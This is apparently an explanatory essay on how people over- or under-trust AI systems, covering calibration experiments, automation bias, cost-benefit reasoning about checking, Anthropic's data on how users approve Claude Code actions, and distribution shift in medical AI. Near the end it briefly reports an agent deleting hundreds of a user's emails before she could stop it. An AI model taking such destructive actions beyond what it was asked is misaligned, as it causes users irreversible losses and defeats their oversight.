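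The researchers then scored eight models by how well people's estimated beliefs matched what each model got right and wrong. If b is the belief that an answer will be correct, the score gives b points when the answer is correct and α(1 − b) points when it is wrong, and the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a larger α, misplaced confidence lowers the score more. Each α corresponds to a user who would give the model a question only if their confidence were above a certain threshold, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable model in the group, scored highest, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

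This is the source of the claim that larger models can mislead people more when errors are serious, and the evidence for it is thin. The gap at the 99% level is only 0.013, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% level. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. By a rough calculation, the estimated belief in those answers was a little over 60% for every model. So the more robust result is that people were too confident in the wrong answers of all eight models, and perhaps slightly more so for GPT-4. The score also averages beliefs rather than counting actual decisions to use a model, and a user who insisted on 99% confidence would rarely act on a belief of 60%. The models are now outdated, and today's would get most of these questions right.

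### Treating an AI as one general ability

Later experiments give more direct evidence that people infer too much from an AI's success, and some of the reasons why. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge an AI as they would a person. Someone who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easy one, so success on a hard problem suggests high overall ability. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems, its success was unrelated to how difficult people found them. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on the problems people find hard.

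The researchers then tested whether experience would correct this. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on all problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on problems that were easy for people and 23% of the time on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a typewriter effect, as chatbots often do, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with the human-like framing, 55% settled on the best policy, but the rest did not, despite seeing the outcomes of their 60 decisions.

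The same habit can also make people trust too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that was accurate overall. Some were mistakes a person might make, and others were not. After seeing the less human mistakes, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human ones. Parents apparently took an odd failure on one question as evidence that the chatbot would do badly on others.

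*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another agent had scored on each set. Some believed the agent was a person and others believed it was an AI, and the researchers had matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Participants expected the AI's scores on different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. Those who received feedback noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but after 16 rounds they still underrated it on its strong topics and overrated it on its weak ones.

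*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar spillover between tasks such as correcting grammar and planning a trip, and suggests that the single chat window encourages it. Someone who uses one assistant for spelling, search and bookings sees one agent and forms one opinion of it, whereas using a separate program for each task would give them an obvious reason to judge each program separately.

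*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), summarising earlier research, notes that trust transfers more readily between similar tasks. This is partly sensible, but people judge similarity by how the tasks look to them, and the two football problems above looked nearly the same to a human reader. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the same problem when language models predicted facts about individuals from a dataset. A model's accuracy varied widely between questions about the same data, and success on the columns that researchers could check often did not carry over to a particular column they couldn't. An analyst who validates a model on the available columns of a survey and then uses it to fill in a missing one is therefore taking a considerable risk.

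A 2023 experiment shows how such a misjudgement can harm people's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks, with or without GPT-4. On tasks that the model handled well, such as developing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12% more of the work, took about 25% less time and produced better results. The researchers designed another task to be just beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the right answer depended on details in interview notes that changed how a spreadsheet should be interpreted. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it.

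The experiment shows that trained professionals couldn't reliably tell, from the task or the model's output, when a task was beyond the model's competence. Dreyfuss and Raux interpret the result similarly, as a loss that occurs when people misjudge whether the model can do a task. The experiment doesn't show that success on the shoe task caused consultants to fail on the brand task, because each consultant did only one kind of task and didn't choose when to use the model. The figures describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one might well handle the brand question.

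### Three hundred successes and one untested condition

An example shows how much depends on assuming that two settings are alike. Suppose a system has succeeded in all 300 attempts under condition A, such as short documents. In real use, 90% of cases will come from A and 10% from an untested condition B, such as long documents.

Calculating an expected failure rate from 300 successes requires a starting assumption, called a prior. A uniform prior means that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely before the first test. If the cases are independent and the failure rate is constant, the expected failure rate after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). For 300 successes, that is 1/302, or about 0.33%.

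Someone who ignores the difference between A and B will apply A's expected failure rate of 0.33% to both. Someone who treats B as entirely unknown will use a uniform prior for its failure rate, which gives an expected failure rate of 50% in B and 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.3% overall. A person might also think there is some chance that B behaves exactly like A, and otherwise know nothing about it.

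| Assumption about B | Expected failure rate in B | Expected failure rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like A | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 90% chance that it behaves like A | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 50% chance that it behaves like A | 25% | 2.8% |
| Entirely unknown | 50% | 5.3% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 16, although the test record is the same in every row. The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic about B, since few people would deploy a system they expected to fail half the time on long documents. A more optimistic prior would shrink the gap, but it would still be an assumption that didn't come from the 300 successes.

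More testing in A hardly helps. With 3,000 successes there instead of 300, the overall figure in the third row falls only from 2.8% to 2.5%. The successes can't settle whether B is like A, because they are just as likely if the two conditions are alike as if they differ. Evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well leaves the odds between them where they were. By contrast, 30 successes in B would bring the overall figure down to about 0.3%. (How many tests a given level of reliance needs is a separate question.)

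If a system has done equally well in twenty different settings, that is some evidence that differences of this sort don't affect it much, and so that it will do well in a new setting. Knowing how the system works can also help show whether such differences matter. A long run of similar cases doesn't show this, even though 300 successes in a row in one setting feel more convincing than 15 in each of twenty.

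Users seldom have A and B labelled in advance. They see 300 documents or emails, and may not have thought of the feature that turns out to matter. The share of B can also change. When Yue moved her agent from the toy inbox to the real one, the untested condition went from none of its work to a large part of it. If all use moves to B, the expected failure rate under the third row's even-odds assumption is 25%.

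### Ariane 5 and Patriot

Engineers knew this problem long before language models. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large for the format, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

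The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected partly to save computing capacity. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true on Ariane 4. But the unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

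The faulty calculation served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. The board presumed that it had stayed in because people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. This is usually good advice, since changing working code can introduce errors. In the worked example's terms, Ariane 4's flights were condition A. Even if every flight had succeeded, that would not have shown whether the software could handle a velocity that Ariane 4 never reached.

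The Patriot air-defence system had a different mismatch in Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In a 2005 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. The board also found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks that leave people no time to deliberate. In the war, however, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

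With those numbers, even a very low rate of mistaken identity is dangerous. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and every sortie had passed within its view, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles. The inquiry also found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, so the software was not the only cause.

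The Patriot case is weaker evidence than Ariane 5 that the trust came from past success. The crews' trust came largely from their training, and no one can say how much of that training rested on the system's record against missiles. But the army did take trust that suited one setting into another. Both cases come from inquiries into disasters. Reused software that works never gets an inquiry, so these cases show how success can mislead but not how often it does.

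### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

An obvious remedy is to have the system report its confidence, so that users can be careful when it meets unfamiliar conditions. AI systems often claim more confidence than their accuracy supports, but people can learn to allow for this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds with an AI that judged which colour of moving dot was more numerous and stated its confidence. In each round, participants had to say whether the AI was correct, and then learned immediately whether they were right. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

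Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI. They did about as well with an underconfident AI and with one whose confidence was a straightforward guide to whether it was right. With a fourth AI, which was more often right when it reported low confidence, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%. In that group, 44% of participants never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

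Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. A participant turns the AI's stated confidence c into a private estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the participant responds to changes in stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the prediction error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Participants began with b at about 0.6, so they took a stated confidence of 50% to mean roughly a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI had b at about −1.9, so they took the same 50% to mean about a 13% chance.

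Without feedback, a user of this kind never receives g, so there is no prediction error to learn from and b and w do not change. The experiment gave people immediate and perfect feedback, and the researchers expect learning to be harder when people find out the correct answer late or never. Someone who has just moved a system into a new condition, where nobody has yet checked its answers, has no such feedback.

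A user's correction for a system's overconfidence may not work in a new setting, because it is based on how confidence related to accuracy in the old one. If the system was modestly overconfident on short documents but is wildly so on long ones, the user's adjustment will be too small. Stated confidence is still useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models were often more accurate on cases where they gave more extreme scores, even when the scores were badly distorted. But a user needs some known correct answers from the new setting to tell how far to rely on this pattern there.

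Users who receive only some of the feedback may be worse off than those who receive none, because an error that nobody notices looks like a success. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a correct recommendation raised trust by about 1.6 points on average and a wrong one lowered it by about 4.3. At those rates, an aid that is wrong 30% of the time loses about 0.2 points of trust per use. If its user notices only half of the errors and counts the rest as successes, trust rises by about 0.7 points per use.

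## Why people stop checking, and what makes them check

Once people are used to a system that usually works, they check it less and notice fewer of its errors. Some of this decline is reasonable, since people who check everything a good system produces save little time by using it. But people decide how much to check largely from the errors they have found so far, and they find fewer errors when they check less.

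### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, and failing to act when the system gives no warning is an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias largely by attention. Complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They pay less attention to the automated task because it seems to need them least. Usually nothing goes wrong, or nothing they notice, so they leave it unchecked for longer next time. On this account, operators can become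 complacent without being lazy or gullible.

People seem to check an automated system less when its reliability is constant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the rest, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with roughly four in five for people whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not the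 reliability varied, so they could see the failures when they had attention to spare.

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Anyone who has to divide their attention will miss some failures, even if they divide it as well as possible. Before calling a person complacent, a researcher must work out how often that person should have looked. In the 1993 experiment, the group whose automation varied in reliability monitored it better, so better monitoring was possible, but that group may have done somewhat worse at steering and managing fuel as a result.

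Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The participants were 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). All of them had instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to point out an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people with only the instruments. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, people followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

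*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded report on closely related research, found that people with an aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. If it raised accuracy by five percentage points on the events it handled and lowered it by 38 on the events it missed, it would do more harm than good once it missed about 12% of all events, assuming that every event mattered equally. The report also compared the same events with and without the aid, and concluded that people missed events because they had the aid, not because they were generally careless.

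In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people handled an automated system's first failure after a long run of correct performance. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. People given wrong advice can act on it without working the problem out themselves, as they would have to if they got no advice. Language models nearly always give an answer, so when they fail, their users usually get wrong advice rather than none.

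Some people who follow a computer's wrong advice never check the instruments. Others read them but decide that the computer must know better, or look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. A rule that makes people open the right screen can help only the first group.

Expertise helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures compare accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

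Alberdi et al. (2009) think researchers are often too quick to blame complacency for such errors. In their view, many come from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, and how a person uses a computer's help depends on the particular case, their own skill and the design of the tool. For example, if a radiologist is unsure about a faint shadow and an accurate system doesn't flag it, they have some reason to treat that as evidence against a tumour. Telling them to be more vigilant would probably achieve little, because they did look at the shadow. They need to know how often the system misses faint tumours.

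### When a check is worth its cost

The objection from Moray and Inagaki calls for a standard of how much checking is enough. A simple one compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose p is the chance that an output contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds it, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

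Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 60 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if p, the probability of an error, is above 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. The table shows how this threshold moves when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.2% |
| The check takes 30 seconds | 1.0% |
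| The check finds only 30% of errors | 11% |
| An error costs 8 hours | 0.5% |
| The checker bears only 10 of the 60 minutes lost | 25% |

In the last row, an error hurts someone else more than the person who checks. If an error takes ten minutes of an employee's time and an hour of a client's, the employee has little reason to check a system that is wrong one time in five, even though checking would save the two of them time overall. This may partly explain why Shaw and Nave's participants overrode about twice as many faulty answers when they were given rewards and feedback.

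A mistaken estimate of the error rate, p, can make skipping the check look sensible. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the user believes it is 2%. The user expects a two-minute check to save about one minute, and skips it. The check would actually save 4.8 minutes on average, so each skipped check wastes 2.8 minutes, or 140 minutes across 50 outputs. Skipping is rational given what the user believes, so advice to "be more careful" doesn't correct the mistaken estimate. Undertrust also wastes time. If the true rate is 1% and the user believes it is 10%, each check wastes about a minute and a half.

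Even a conscientious user can easily underestimate the error rate. Someone who checks every output and counts the errors they find is measuring p × d, because their checks miss some errors. If p is 5% and d is 80%, they will find errors in about 4% of outputs. That is just below the 4.2% threshold, so they will conclude that checking isn't worth it, although at the true rate of 5% it is. Luck can also make the estimate too low. If checks find errors in 4% of outputs, about 44% of users will find none in their first 20 checks.

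Once people stop checking, they stop collecting evidence about how well the system works. If it later gets worse, or they start using it for a different kind of work, they will notice errors only after the errors do damage. For example, a user who saw 300 successes on short documents and assumed the estimated failure rate of 0.33% also held for long ones would see no reason to check the long ones.

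This exposes a gap in the formula, which counts only the errors that a check prevents. The user also learns something about p from each check, which helps them decide whether to check later outputs. This information is most useful when the user knows least, at the start and after any change in operating conditions. So it can make sense to check the first outputs in a new setting even if the estimated error rate is below the threshold, and to keep checking a few at random after that.

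The formula also treats d as fixed, but people are worse at finding rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of a system's errors when it makes fewer of them. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. Many of the misses seem to have been hasty responses by people who had got used to answering "no".

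### How people supervise a coding agent

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, so they can't show how checking changes over months of real work. The best public data on this come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. During the period covered, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn these requests off.

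Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

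Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company cautions that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each step. It adds that software is easier to supervise than most work, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works. The same change might come more slowly in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

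The data also allow a less flattering interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let over 90% of steps run without intervening. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for interruptions, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, so an interruption is weak evidence that someone was watching for danger. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the report came out in February, a user had to average about five a day, so the "experienced" users are also very heavy users, and some may have approved everything from the start.

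Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. About half of the people who used the command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

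A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every word and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and catches 80% of dangerous commands, each of which would otherwise lose the user eight hours of work, reading still saves time on average when more than about one prompt in 2,300 is dangerous. Rejected plans are also an imperfect comparison, because a user can reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

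Testing whether people read permission prompts requires showing them a dangerous command and seeing how they respond. For the later post, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

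Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It designed the comparison and published it on its own product blog, in a post announcing that an automated alternative to manual approval will become the default on several of its plans. That alternative looks better if people review prompts badly. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the setting may matter much more. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at stake, so by the formula they had little reason to read carefully. A developer with a production database to lose might do considerably better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

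Most of the failure must also have a cause other than fatigue. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have caught 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Perhaps they never read the prompts, or read them without recognising the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Fatigue may partly explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

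The usage data fit a sensible change in supervision reasonably well, and the test suggests that the older method of approving each action wasn't protecting people much anyway, since it caught only one dangerous command in seven. Whether watching and interrupting is an adequate replacement depends on whether the user can undo the damage. A developer can usually restore a file ten minutes after a bad edit, but may not be able to restore a deleted database. Anthropic estimates, again using its own model, that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers appear irreversible. A user who switches off all approvals loses the check on those actions too. Summer Yue noticed within minutes that her agent was deleting her mail, and by then hundreds of messages had gone.

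The same figures are a reason to ask for approval less often. A hundred prompts a day at ten seconds each take about 17 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. If the agent asked only before actions that the user couldn't undo, and explained the consequences plainly, each request would deserve more attention. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with requests when they are few and readable, but nobody has shown from these data that people would also catch more of the dangerous commands.

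### What makes people check

A good remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Many experiments measure the first effect more carefully than the second, and their tasks differ too much to rank the remedies by effect size. But the direction of the effects is fairly clear for several common remedies.

One way to get people to check is to let them experience failures in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people operated a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they were just as complacent about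 the system's diagnoses and made as many errors of commission.

The experiment had 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on diagnoses. But if the result is right, practice with one type of failure does little to protect against another. For instance, a company that trains its staff with examples of an assistant refusing to answer shouldn't expect them to get better at spotting a confident wrong answer. Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents generalized much more broadly, judging a whole chatbot by one odd reply. Perhaps people see an alarm and a diagnosis as separate functions, but see every reply in a chat window as coming from the same source.

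Jones and colleagues warned the comparison group in that experiment that their advisor might be wrong. This was equivalent to a written warning, and it was less effective than experience. These students also accepted many of the advisor's false answers. Users can't tell from a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" which outputs to check. A user who took it seriously could only trust everything a little less, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. With a more specific statement, such as "the agent may lose typed instructions in long sessions", users at least know where to check. Even that can backfire, since Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid might err restored people's trust in it whether or not the aid deserved it.

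Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. One version made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third made them ask for it. Taken together, these versions led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than versions that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

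Deciding first probably works because it makes checking easier. Once people have their own answer, they can quickly compare it with the machine's, and a disagreement is hard to overlook. But people also become attached to their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. For these specialists, deciding first reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Similarly, the trivia players in the experiment by Gor and colleagues missed good suggestions more often than they accepted bad ones. Deciding first is therefore a better remedy where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right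 one.

Explanations often make people less likely to check an AI's answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people do three tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and did not make the person and AI more accurate together. A plausible explanation is some evidence that an answer is right, but a model can usually produce one for a wrong answer too.

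The exception is an explanation that makes the answer quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. A larger reward for the right answer also reduced it. In the formula's terms, a good explanation lowers c, and a reward raises the part of L that the checker feels. This is good evidence that, at least in mazes, people respond to how much effort checking takes, and that overreliance isn't simply a fixed feature of human thinking. A citation that opens at the relevant sentence should help in the same way, but three paragraphs of reasoning may take more effort to check than the answer.

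Showing users how confident a system is has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people follow it more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't. It didn't make their decisions more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't and so couldn't improve on its doubtful answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested wording instead of numbers, with 404 people answering medical questions. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Both methods depend on the system being less confident when it is wrong, which users can't assume under new operating conditions.

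People may check more carefully when they are held accountable for their work. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) describes an experiment in which some participants were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission. An organisation can copy this by making someone answerable for the quality of approved outputs. But if it also judges that person by the number of outputs approved per hour, time spent checking counts against them, which may cancel the effect.

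In some jobs, people are kept alert with planted errors. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons among real luggage, and screeners find out afterwards whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare and gives immediate feedback. It also measures d, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, which most organisations that put "a human in the loop" have never measured. Anthropic's test of permission prompts did the same thing once per session, without the feedback. An organisation could regularly test its own reviewers this way, though they would spend some time on fake errors. The result would apply only to the types of error that somebody thought to plant.

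## How changed conditions degrade an AI system's performance

Someone who has stopped checking an AI system is safe only as long as it keeps working as well as it used to. Its performance may get worse even if nobody alters it. The data it receives can stop matching the data its developers used when a clinic buys a new camera, a hospital starts treating healthier patients, or doctors change which tests they order. Such distribution shifts have several causes, which degrade performance in different ways. Many of the best-measured examples come from medicine, where staff usually find out eventually which patients were ill.

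### Changed inputs

In the simplest kind of shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested two image classifiers under such shifts. ResNet-50, which is widely used, correctly identified 76% of ordinary test photographs, 61% after a sharp change in brightness and 20% after heavy pixelation. BiT, a larger classifier trained on more data, correctly identified 86%, 72% and 56%. A claim that a classifier copes with poor images therefore means little unless it specifies what is wrong with the images.

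Google's eye-screening system had this problem in Thailand. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and Google put its accuracy at over 90%, similar to that of specialists. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, and a clinic that sent its photographs away could wait ten weeks for a result. The system was meant to return one in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what the clinics could produce.

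MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload every image, and slow connections caused queues. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

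An earlier test could not have revealed the rejections, because all of its images were good enough to grade. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The designers had deliberately made the system refuse images that it might misread, since a system that accepted everything could have missed disease. But their plan depended on clinics being able to supply good photographs, and patients whose photographs were bad had to make an extra trip.

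### Changed frequency of the outcome

The condition a system is meant to detect can also become rarer or more common while individual cases look the same. When it becomes rarer, a larger share of alarms is false. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A hospital develops the test on a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, then uses it on all admissions, where 2% do. The table shows the results per thousand patients.

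| Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

If p is the share of patients with the condition, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The calculation is easier in odds. A patient with the condition is eight times as likely to set off the alarm as a patient without it (80% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by eight. That raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1 on the ward, but from 1:49 to only about 1:6 among all admissions. Staff who move with the test from the ward to all admissions should therefore trust an alarm less. They should also trust the absence of an alarm more, because patients who don't set it off are free of the condition 99.5% of the time among all admissions, compared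 with 94.7% on the ward.

A hospital system near Boston recorded figures close to those in the second row. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, supplies the model, and the study used its second version. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalisations. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alarms were right, almost exactly what the formula gives.

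The formula predicts less well for a different group of patients, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 (7.0%) as in those under 34 (0.7%). Using the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts that about 27% of alarms would be right for the older group and 3% for the younger. The actual shares were 13.7% and 22.9%. Many older patients had high scores without having sepsis, so specificity was only 67.8% for them, compared with 99.2% for the younger group. Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the 22.9% is imprecise, but it is far above the predicted 3%. A hospital that knows how common a condition is among its own patients still needs to measure the alarm's sensitivity and specificity for them.

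### A changed relation between input and outcome

Sometimes the meaning of an input changes. Suppose a model has learned to treat an order for a lactate test as a sign of danger, because doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital starts testing every new patient, the order no longer indicates suspected sepsis, and the model will overestimate the risk for healthy people. Clearer images or a different alarm threshold won't fix this, because the pattern the model learned no longer holds.

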